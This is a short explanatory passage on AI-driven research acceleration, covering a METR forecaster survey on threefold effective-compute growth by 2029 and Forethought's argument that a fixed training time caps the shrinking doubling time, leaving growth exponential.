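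In August 2025, before most of the evidence on coding agents appeared, forecasters surveyed by METR thought a threefold acceleration in effective computing (which combines more chips with better software) was unlikely by 2029. Experts gave it a median chance of 20 percent, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave it 8 percent.

The time each cycle takes also matters. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can become infinite only if that time rapidly approaches zero. It also finds that infinite growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, and that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

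In the example with r = 2, the tenth doubling takes only about 16 days. But a new model has to finish training before it can help with the next one. If training and testing took at least three months, and each new model were twice as efficient as the last, the doubling time would stop falling after the fifth doubling. Efficiency would then grow 16-fold a year for as long as the improvements lasted, which is extremely fast but only exponential. To go faster, the AI researchers would have to shorten the training runs or make each new model more than twice as efficient as the last.
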